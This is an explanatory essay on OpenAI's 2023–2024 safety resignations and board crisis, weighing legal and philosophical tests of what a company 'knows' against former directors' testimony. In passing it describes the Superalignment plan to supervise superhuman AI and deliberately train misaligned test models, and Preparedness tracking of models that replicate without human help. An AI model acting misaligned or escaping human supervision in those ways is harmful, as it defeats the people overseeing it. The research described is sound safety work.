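# What the OpenAI Safety Departures and Warnings of 2023–2024 Show About What the Company Knew

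## OpenAI's board, safety teams and the events of 2022–2024

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next two years, it lost many of the people responsible for keeping its systems safe. Its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after which most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Safety researchers resigned through 2024, and the company disbanded two of their teams. Several of those who left said publicly that the board had received wrong information about safety procedures, that safety had lost out to products, or that their contracts had kept them from speaking.

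Whether OpenAI knew it was neglecting safety when the people responsible for safety said so depends on who at the company was supposed to hear about safety and what exactly they heard. OpenAI hired these people to notice such problems, which is a reason to think the company knew. But it also employed hundreds of others, including safety specialists who stayed, and a warning that one manager hears may never reach the directors.

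### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and wanted to raise the money from investors. OpenAI (2019) announced a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a negotiated cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only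 a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

The commercial arm later became OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft held a minority economic interest. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025), the charity, OpenAI, Inc., owned a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business, while a holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors. The order of priorities stayed the same under the operating agreement, which is quoted by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's later restructuring. The company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles was to "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

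OpenAI's directors had considerable powers on paper. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, notes that they could hire and dismiss the chief executive, as an ordinary corporate board can, and could also declare that OpenAI had attained AGI, which would end any further right of Microsoft and other partners to its technology. But the directors did not run the company. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about the role of nonprofit boards as a paid expert witness for Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who later sued it. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers and employees but leaves management to them, and that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important duties. Such a board learns much of what it knows from the executives it supervises.

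At the start of November 2023, the nonprofit board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These independent directors held no equity in the company, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's removal.

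OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to advance a stated mission and to consider interests beyond its shareholders'. The foundation still appoints the company's directors. It held a 26 percent stake in the company at the time of the change, slightly less than Microsoft's.

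### The safety bodies and whom they answered to

Safety work below the level of the directors lay with several groups, which OpenAI created at different times and which reported in different directions.

The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, was the oldest of them. It was separate from the board of directors. Microsoft (2023) dates the body's procedures to 2021 in an account of its safety policies for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds. When a new model crossed one, their staff documented the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, drawing where appropriate on adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Deployment Safety Board reviewed the model before its first release. OpenAI (2023) wrote in its submission to the summit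 that the body approved deployments by either company, that GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review, and that decisions about whether to train a model were outside its scope. OpenAI did not mention any duty for the body to report to the nonprofit's directors.

The Superalignment team worked on a more distant problem. Alignment means getting AI systems to act reliably as people intend, and this team's task was to achieve it for systems much smarter than any person. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and his co-lead, Jan Leike, argued that existing methods would fail because they rely on human supervision, and humans cannot reliably supervise AI far more intelligent than they are. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to have it carry the work further. To test their techniques,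 they would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the techniques caught them. They gave themselves four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, a fixed amount that would not grow as the company acquired more. Other teams remained responsible for the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. Sutskever was also a director, which gave Superalignment a direct link to the nonprofit board until November 2023.

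OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in October 2023, under Aleksander Madry, to measure what its future models could do if people misused them or if they acted on their own. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists the dangers the team was to track: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that replicate and adapt without human help.

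OpenAI (2023) set out this team's reporting lines on December 18, 2023, in the first, "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework. The team was to rate models as low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower. The team would report monthly to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, to the company's leadership and to the nonprofit board. The advisory group would make recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate would make the decisions and could do so without the group. The directors could reverse those decisions and would receive the relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask". OpenAI adopted these rules about four weeks after Altman's return, so they did not govern what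 the directors who dismissed him had been entitled to see.

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, an advisory group, and advised OpenAI's executives and nonprofit board. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he describes advising on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were ready to handle increasingly powerful AI. His previous team, Policy Research, started OpenAI's program of testing by outside experts and led the work on its first several system cards, the documents in which the company describes a model's behavior and risks. Rosie Campbell, a member of AGI Readiness, testified in the Musk case that the team was particularly concerned about a small number of companies coming to control a disproportionate share of AI capability.

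### Timeline

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $10 billion in the company within a few months, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model.
- July 5, 2023: OpenAI announced the Superalignment team. In the same month it joined other AI companies in making voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
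- October 26, 2023: OpenAI described its new Preparedness team in its submission to the British summit.
- November 17, 2023: The nonprofit board dismissed Altman, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
- November 19–21, 2023: Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, took over from Murati for two days, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. Hundreds of employees threatened to resign unless Altman came back, as Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, recalled six months later. Altman returned. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.
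- December 18, 2023: OpenAI published the beta Preparedness Framework.
- Mid-May 2024: Sutskever and Leike resigned, and Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products". On May 17 Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold it into its broader research. Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on AI governance, had also left in the preceding months.
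- Later in May 2024: Press reports described exit agreements that barred departing employees from criticizing the company. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure on May 22.
- May 28, 2024: The nonprofit board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical decisions. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it: Bret Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself.
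- June 4, 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks from AI.
- September 2024: Murati resigned.
- October 23, 2024: Brundage announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was splitting up the AGI Readiness team. Its economists moved to the company's new chief economist, and the remaining staff went to other teams. Fortune (2024) reported the next day that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had already left by August.
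- Late 2024: Campbell left, having found no other post at OpenAI in which to do the work she wanted to do.

Fortune and Salib both reported Superalignment's closure in May 2024, as it happened. Their date is more reliable than the one in Piedmont Exedra's summary of Campbell's testimony, which places the closure at the end of 2024, together with that of AGI Readiness.

### Process facts and adequacy judgments

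The people involved in these events made claims that require different kinds of proof. Some are about procedure and can be checked, such as whether anyone reviewed a model before its release or what an executive told the directors. Others are judgments about whether safety work is sufficient for the risks, on which informed people can differ.

One example of a process fact comes from 2022. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board and against OpenAI's advice. Someone with access to the review file and the launch date could check whether Microsoft had clearance without having to judge how dangerous GPT-4 was.

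When Brundage left OpenAI, he said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. This was a judgment of adequacy, which company records can't settle because it depends on what future systems will be able to do, how hard they will be to control, and what counts as ready. Brundage did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find the statement controversial. He treated whether the company was on track to be ready in time as a separate question, which he thought depended on safety culture, regulation and how difficult the technical problems proved to be.

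Proof that OpenAI released a model without a review would not show whether its safety work as a whole was good enough, because the model could have been harmless. A researcher's sincere belief that the work fell short also does not show that anyone broke a rule, since a company can follow all its procedures even when they are too weak for the danger.

People often combine a fact about a process with a judgment about whether it was adequate. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's staff had "just nine days" to test the safety of GPT-4o, which the company launched in May 2024. Calendars and messages could confirm the nine days, but "just" expresses a judgment that the time was too short. A manager could have known that staff had nine days and thought that was plenty.

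## What it takes for a company to know something

Saying that a manager knew staff had nine days to test GPT-4o is a narrower claim than saying that OpenAI knew it. People make the broader claim on very different evidence, because some mean only that an employee had the information, while others mean that the company had accepted it and was acting on it.

### Four tests

The weakest test is whether at least one employee knows. A company passes if an engineer notices that a model reached customers before its safety review, even if she never tells anyone. A company with hundreds of employees passes this test so easily that the result shows little about how it was run.

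A stricter test is whether a responsible manager knows, meaning someone whose job covers the matter and who has some authority to act on it. Who that is depends on the matter, so what Jan Leike knew about Superalignment's work counts for more than what he heard about a product launch.

Proof that someone told the decision-makers is stronger still. At OpenAI, the decision-makers could be the executives who approved a release or the directors who could overrule them. One director may also know something that the rest of the board does not. Ilya Sutskever was a director until November 2023 and held other jobs at the company, and the other directors could have voted without hearing what he learned in those jobs.

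Under the strictest test, a company knows something only if it has adopted it as its own view. It does this through a procedure that its members accept as settling the matter, such as passing a board resolution, or having executives approve a risk assessment and plan the company's work around it. Even if every senior person privately thought the company's testing was too thin, the company would not have adopted that view if every approved document described the testing as sufficient. A critic could still fairly call those documents dishonest.

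Judges have chosen between tests like these in cases about a bank, a government contractor and an ice cream maker. Each case depended on a particular statute or duty and none involved AI, so readers can use them to interpret the OpenAI evidence but not to predict how a court would rule on it.

### Imputation and collective knowledge

Under the rule of imputation, courts treat what an employee learns within the scope of the job as known to the employer. A company can learn things only through the people who work for it, and without the rule it could escape responsibility by leaving awkward facts with junior staff. For many legal purposes, the weakest test is therefore enough. The main limit is the scope of the job. If an OpenAI accountant had overheard a researcher's worries at a party, courts would not attribute the accountant's knowledge to OpenAI.

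Collective knowledge is a contested extension of this rule, in which a court adds up what several employees separately know. Bownes (1987) gave the best-known defense of it, writing for a federal appeals court in Boston in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* The law required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough handed one teller at the same branch two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies but acquitted McDonough and the branch's two former head tellers.

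The crime required willfulness, so the prosecution had to show that the bank knew of its duty to report. The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that it did. The bank knew if any employee knew, within the scope of the job, that withdrawals by several checks required a report. Jurors could also combine what different employees knew, so that if Employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all".

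She also told jurors they could find intent if an employee had willfully failed to file a report or if the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". To judge the bank's indifference, they were to consider how it had taught its staff the law, checked their compliance and responded to the information it received.

The bank objected that these instructions let jurors convict it merely for having poor internal communications. Bownes disagreed. He reasoned that large companies split their operations into small components, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of what its employees know about the components, whether or not the people handling one component know what the people handling another are doing. Because the bank was divided this way, he called the instruction on collective knowledge "not only proper but necessary".

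Suppose that one OpenAI employee knows that customers are using a new model, another knows that no reviewer has approved it, and a third knows that the company's rules require approval before release. Under the reasoning in the bank's case, OpenAI would know that it had released a model in breach of its own rules, even though none of the three employees knew all three facts.

But the evidence against the bank was stronger than this theory required. Both head tellers knew about McDonough's withdrawals and the bank's reporting obligations. A former teller testified that one of them knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed nothing because McDonough was "a good customer". A May 1983 memo instructed all branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed the obligation with the two head tellers.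 The court therefore approved pooling employees' knowledge in a case where particular people already had most of it. In August 1984, the branch manager and a head teller learned directly that the withdrawals were reportable, and the court let the jury consider the bank's inaction after that as evidence of its earlier state of mind.

In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (Tatel, 2010), a civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to combine what different employees knew to decide what their company knew. SAIC was a contractor that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive material. It had promised the commission that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies on a project that involved such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who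 knowingly submits false claims for payment. The trial judge told jurors to consider employees' knowledge "as if it was added together and combined into one collective pool". They found against SAIC, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million.

Tatel set aside the False Claims Act judgment and sent that part of the case back for a new trial. The act defines knowledge as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. Under the pooled instruction, jurors could have found that SAIC acted knowingly even if no individual was aware of both the commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. They would then have punished a failure of communication as fraud. But some employees apparently did know about both the contract and the conflicting work, and a jury could properly have found against SAIC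 based on what they knew.

Tatel distinguished the bank's case partly because guilty intent there had depended on specific employees. That oversimplifies the case a little, since the jury could also have found intent in the organization's indifference. His other ground is more persuasive. Bownes had worried that companies would escape liability by dividing up what they know, and Congress had already addressed that problem in the False Claims Act by covering deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard.

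Together, the two cases suggest that pooling employees' knowledge can show what information a company had but is poor evidence that the company meant to deceive anyone. If the three employees in the OpenAI example never told each other what they knew, the company still had all the information it needed to discover the breach. But if OpenAI told the public that it had reviewed every model, it would not necessarily have been lying.

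### Whose state of mind counts

Securities law often deals with that kind of false statement. A company commits securities fraud when it misleads investors about something important, either knowing that its statement is false or recklessly disregarding a substantial risk that it is. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter. To decide whether a company had it, courts have to decide whose knowledge and intentions count as the company's.

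*Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (Posner, 2008) concerned a maker of fiber-optic network equipment. Tellabs had told investors that its main product was "still going strong" and that the successor was "available now". According to the complaint, Tellabs was flooding customers with tens of millions of dollars' worth of the older product that they had not requested. Its largest customer had halved its orders, and Tellabs shipped none of the new product during the period in dispute.

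Posner compared the inference of fraud with an innocent explanation, in which a clerk in the finance department accidentally overstates the company's earnings, other employees pass the figure up in good faith, and the chief executive announces it. The executives may have been careless, but nobody intended to deceive. Combining the clerk's mistake with the chief executive's announcement would give the company "a state of mind that none of its employees had". Posner therefore looked for intent among the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it. He still thought collective intent was possible, and wrote that a panel of judges who agree on a decision can have one even if they do not all accept everything in the opinion.

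He also did not require investors to name the person responsible. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, someone senior enough to approve the announcement must have known it was false. He found it "exceedingly unlikely" that mere carelessness explained Tellabs's statements about its two most important products. This reasoning is strongest when the statement is specific and the subject is central to the business. It would work well against a company that claimed to have tested a model it had never tested, but badly against one that called its testing rigorous, because an executive could honestly hold that opinion.

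Other courts used different rules for deciding whose knowledge counts as the company's. Moore (2014), in *In re Omnicare, Inc. Securities Litigation*, surveyed them for the federal appeals court that covers Ohio and its neighbors. Some judges considered only the knowledge of the people responsible for the statement. An earlier decision of her own court was worded broadly enough to count the knowledge of any employee. She thought the narrow approach could reward a company for keeping its departments from sharing information, while the broad one could make a company liable because a junior employee in another country knew something its spokesman did not. Her compromise was to count the knowledge of the person who made the statement, anyone who authorized, prepared or approved it or supplied information for it, and any senior manager or director who later ratified, tolerated or recklessly disregarded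 it.

Moore's case shows that an internal expert's findings can reach a committee without establishing what the chief executive knew. The expert, John Stone, was in a position close to that of a safety team. He was head of internal audit at Omnicare, which supplied medicines to the elderly. According to the complaint, his first audit found false claims for government reimbursement at all eighteen pharmacies he examined, and he took the results to the company's audit and compliance committees. Omnicare's annual filings continued to state that it believed its billing materially complied with the law. The trial court still dismissed the shareholders' suit because they had not connected any of the executives they sued to specific knowledge of fraudulent claims, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

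The same appeals court later separated knowledge from intent. Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit* (2016), a law firm's summary, describes an executive at General Cable who allegedly knew of theft and accounting errors in Brazil in January but did not report them to the company until September 2012. The court imputed his knowledge to General Cable. It did not impute his state of mind, because its rule allowed that only if he had made a public misstatement. For OpenAI, intent matters where critics allege that the company misled its board, staff or the public. The question of what the company knew is narrower, and knowledge can be imputed much more broadly than intent.

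### Willful blindness

A person is willfully blind if he deliberately avoids confirming a fact he believes is probably true, and courts can treat this as knowledge. In the bank's case, the trial judge told jurors they could infer knowledge if a defendant had consciously avoided learning about the reporting requirements, and Bownes approved that instruction.

Congress had large companies in mind when it wrote deliberate ignorance into the False Claims Act in 1986. Tatel quotes a Senate report on the "ostrich-like" behavior of officers who insulate themselves from what their subordinates are doing. A court may also find deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if a contractor organized itself so that it could not learn facts that made its claims false. But Congress did not mean to punish honest mistakes or ordinary negligence, and it gave contractors only a "limited duty to inquire".

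An executive who cancels a safety test because he expects the model to fail is willfully blind, and so is a manager who suspects a serious flaw and tells staff not to investigate it. An executive who leaves a request for more testing unread during a busy launch may be negligent, perhaps seriously, but he was not avoiding an answer he expected. In all three cases the company's files contain no test result, so to tell the cases apart, an investigator needs messages or testimony about why nobody ran the test.

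### What directors must arrange to hear

Directors can also be at fault for what they do not know. In Delaware, whose courts decide many company law disputes, directors have a duty to oversee the business, and that duty includes making sure that important information can reach them.

The duty takes its name from a health-care company, Caremark, which paid about $250 million after investigations into whether it had paid doctors to refer patients. Shareholders accused the directors of failing to supervise the staff. Allen (1996) had to decide in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* whether a proposed settlement was fair, and thought it very unlikely that a court would have found a breach. Caremark had about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Its lawyers regularly revised a guide to contracts with doctors, its ethics manual gave staff a confidential hotline, and an outside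 auditor had told a board committee that the company's controls had no material weaknesses. The size of the losses and the directors' failure to foresee them did not imply that the directors had neglected their duty.

That made the standard easy for directors to meet. Wachtell Lipton's *The Delaware Supreme Court Refines the Rules of Risk Management* (2019) explains that courts traditionally held directors liable only for an "utter failure to attempt to assure a reasonable information and reporting system exists".

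Managers at Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream manufacturer, may have known about a danger that its directors did not. In early 2015, an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can kill, led the company to recall all its products, stop production at every plant and lay off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A shareholder sued the directors. *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019) quotes the court's account of the complaint, which alleged that managers had received reports that included positive tests for listeria and that the board's minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors.

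Atkins and Lockwood (2019), in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, report that the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived the suit after a lower court had dismissed it. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring central risks, and the judges could infer from the facts in the complaint that the board had no such system. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court answered one of the defenses by saying that nominal compliance with food regulations did not imply that the board was monitoring food safety.

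The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so the shareholder had not yet proved these allegations. Such claims rarely succeed. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, and *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, explains that this means the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Directors can know that without knowing about the danger itself, so Blue Bell's directors could have been in bad faith about oversight without having heard of a single positive test.

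Under imputation, Blue Bell knew about the listeria because its managers did, even though its board, on the facts alleged, did not. Likewise, if OpenAI's executives withheld a safety problem from the directors, this would be evidence that management knew about the problem and the board did not. The rules OpenAI adopted in December 2023, with monthly reports to the board, look like the kind of system the Delaware judges wanted. However, the comparison is only about good practice, because shareholders of business corporations brought both Delaware suits and OpenAI's directors governed a charity.

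### Philosophers on group knowledge

Courts ask when it is fair to hold a company responsible, while philosophers ask whether a group can literally believe or know something, and they favor different tests.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organization can be an agent in its own right if it forms judgments about the world, has aims, and acts on both with reasonable consistency. Its judgments depend on those of its members but need not match the majority's view on every point, partly because majority votes on linked questions can contradict one another. The organization needs some procedure for reaching a coherent position, and the result is its view. This is close to the test of adoption. A memo that nobody with authority adopted would not be OpenAI's view, however many employees agreed with it.

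In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Jennifer Lackey objects to defining a company's beliefs as whatever its leaders officially accept. Under that definition, a tobacco company could come to believe a convenient falsehood because its leaders agreed to assert it, and it would no longer be lying when it repeated it. On her account, a group believes something when a significant share of its operative members, those with authority over the matter, believe it and their reasons are coherent when put together. So what OpenAI's executives and safety leads actually thought would matter more than what they approved.

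Lackey adds that a group's belief is justified only if it would survive the members disclosing all their relevant evidence and discussing it rationally. OpenAI's leaders might have sincerely believed that a model was safe while a safety team held results that would have changed their minds. The company's belief would then be unjustified, but the company would not have known that the model was unsafe.

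In *Social Knowing* (2010), Alexander Bird holds that a group can know something that none of its members has in mind. He imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery in a journal. Years later, everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Bird thinks science still knows the result, because a researcher who needs it can look it up. Such a group needs ways to produce mostly true information and to make it available to members who will use it. On this view, OpenAI could still know the contents of a forgotten test report in its files. Lackey has argued against accounts like Bird's because a group can hardly act on something none of its members is aware of.

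The three accounts would treat the unreviewed model differently. On List and Pettit's account, the company has not yet judged that it broke its rules, and on Lackey's, no operative member believes that it did. Bird's answer would depend on how the company stores and shares information. If a release database listed customer use and review status side by side, OpenAI might know about the breach before anyone looked. If the facts existed only in the memories of three people who never spoke to each other, his account would give little reason to say that OpenAI knew.

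### Truth and good grounds

A company, like a person, can know something only if it is true and there are good grounds for believing it, since a lucky guess is not knowledge. A safety researcher can be sincerely alarmed enough to give up a valuable job and still be mistaken.

Someone can also know the facts without knowing that anything is wrong, as Tatel recognized in SAIC's case. Jurors might have accepted that SAIC's employees knew about its other clients but reasonably believed that these relationships created no conflict.

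Once a researcher tells an executive that safety work is falling short, the executive knows that a qualified person thinks so. If several people with access to the test results agree, ignoring their warnings may become reckless. But it takes further evidence to show that the safety staff were right and that the executive had good reason to believe them.

The table lists the evidence each test requires when a proposition is true and well grounded. It includes collective knowledge and willful blindness, which some courts accept in place of direct knowledge.

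| Test | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some employee knew | A message or testimony showing that one person learned the fact through the job |
| Several employees knew it between them | Proof of who held each piece; to show intent as well, usually a person who acted knowingly or recklessly |
| A responsible manager knew | A report to the person in charge of the matter, or that person's own messages or testimony |
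| A responsible person was willfully blind | Signs that the person suspected the answer and took steps to avoid confirming it |
| Someone told the decision-makers | Minutes, briefing papers or consistent accounts from people who were present |
| The company adopted the view as its own | A resolution, approved assessment or policy that states the view, and decisions based on it |

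## What former directors said the board was not told

OpenAI's directors fired Altman for a lack of candor but gave the public no examples. Six months later, Helen Toner gave some, including a claim that he had misinformed the board about safety processes. In 2026, she and Tasha McCauley repeated much of the complaint under oath. If they are right, the board had the power to overrule OpenAI's executives but lacked information that someone below it had.

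### The first explanations

The directors announced Altman's dismissal on OpenAI's website on November 17, 2023. They wrote that they had followed a "deliberative review process", that his lack of candor was "hindering" the board's ability to exercise its responsibilities, and that they no longer had confidence in him. The word "safety" appears twice, both times in a description of Mira Murati's job, which covered research, product and safety. The directors did not connect safety with Altman's removal, but they restated the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, so a reader could guess that the responsibilities they meant included safety.

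Three days later, the new interim chief executive seemed to rule out safety as the reason for Altman's removal. Shear (2023) wrote in a public post that he had checked the board's reasons before accepting the job. He said the directors "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

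Shear spoke to the directors only days after the dismissal, before anyone had much time to revise the story, though he also had employees and Microsoft to reassure. He denied a disagreement about safety, but the directors could have agreed with Altman about how dangerous a model was and still have decided that they couldn't rely on what he told them about how staff had checked it.

### Toner's examples

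Toner made some public remarks in December 2023, when *One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023) reported her complaint that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. She gave a fuller account in late May 2024, soon after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned.

She and McCauley published an article in *The Economist* on May 26. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they stood by the dismissal and cited the board's duty to provide independent oversight. They thought Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, but they concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner,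 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Someone could reject this judgment about institutions while accepting everything the two former directors said about Altman.

Toner was more concrete two days later in a podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She also said he had given the directors inaccurate information on several occasions about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, she said this made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes were working or what might need to change. She did not name a model or a date, but her later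 testimony about the review of particular models supplied some of the missing detail.

Her other examples had less to do with safety. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, notes that Altman had given up control of the fund the month before the interview. But the board did know about another of his interests, according to Local News Matters (2026). Former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board knew he and Greg Brockman had stakes in Helion Energy, a fusion company from which OpenAI considered buying power. Neither man voted on the deal. Zilis disliked it because Helion had not yet shown that it could produce power at scale.

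Toner also described a dispute over a paper on AI safety that she co-wrote in October 2023. The paper mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", ways around a model's safeguards, and Hetzner reports that it presented the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival company, more favorably. She testified that Altman told her he was concerned about its content while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. On the podcast she accused him of then lying to other directors to push her off the board. By her account, they were already discussing whether to dismiss him, so the dispute cannot have started that discussion. Of her examples, this is also the one she had the most personal reason to resent.

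She said that no single incident led the four directors to dismiss Altman. He could always offer "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", she said, and it took years of this for them to conclude that they could not believe him. She rejected the rumor that a technical breakthrough had frightened them.

### Notice of ChatGPT

Toner's simplest claim is that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on the podcast. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated the claim under oath.

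Two other former directors supported Toner's account at the Musk trial. McCauley testified that Altman had failed to tell the board about the decision to launch, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Zilis as saying the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". It also notes that she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, which is a good reason to give her support less weight. Toner and McCauley were not neutral either, since they had lost their seats in a fight with Altman. Still, each of the three knew firsthand what she had been told, and their accounts agree.

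When Toner spoke of "the board", she must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and must have known about the launch of ChatGPT. Some directors therefore knew about the launch and did not tell the others.

OpenAI's managers may have had an innocent reason for not telling the board about ChatGPT. The company offered it as a free research preview, and developers had already been using closely related models for months, so managers could have thought the launch too minor to report. The strength of this excuse depends on what Altman usually told the outside directors. If he briefed them on every small product but left out ChatGPT, he probably hid it, but if he seldom briefed them on products, he may not have thought about telling them.

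Toner's testimony points toward the less deliberate explanation. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she said. Daily Journal connects the remark with ChatGPT. Local News Matters places it in a passage about GPT-4, which it calls "ChatGPT-4", and says the board "did not know about it beforehand". Either the directors were unaware of both launches beforehand or one reporter confused the two products. In both versions Toner was describing a habit, which makes it less likely that anyone chose to hide ChatGPT in particular and more likely that the board was badly informed about much else.

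### The complaint under oath

McCauley's testimony was broader than Toner's podcast examples. She had joined the board in November 2018, attracted by a structure she thought could resist investor pressure. That structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. Piedmont Exedra reports that she described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. She spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behavior and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They were also hearing that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

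Toner similarly testified that the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said their deliberations began when Sutskever, who also wrote a critical memo to the board, confided his concerns to her.

On the podcast in 2024, she had complained of inaccurate information about processes. Her testimony, as reported by Local News Matters, went further in one respect when she said Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. On their own, these words add little to the earlier complaint, because they do not identify any risk that Altman knew about and hid. Testimony that he concealed a particular risk would be stronger evidence of what management knew, since he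 would have had to know about the risk to conceal it.

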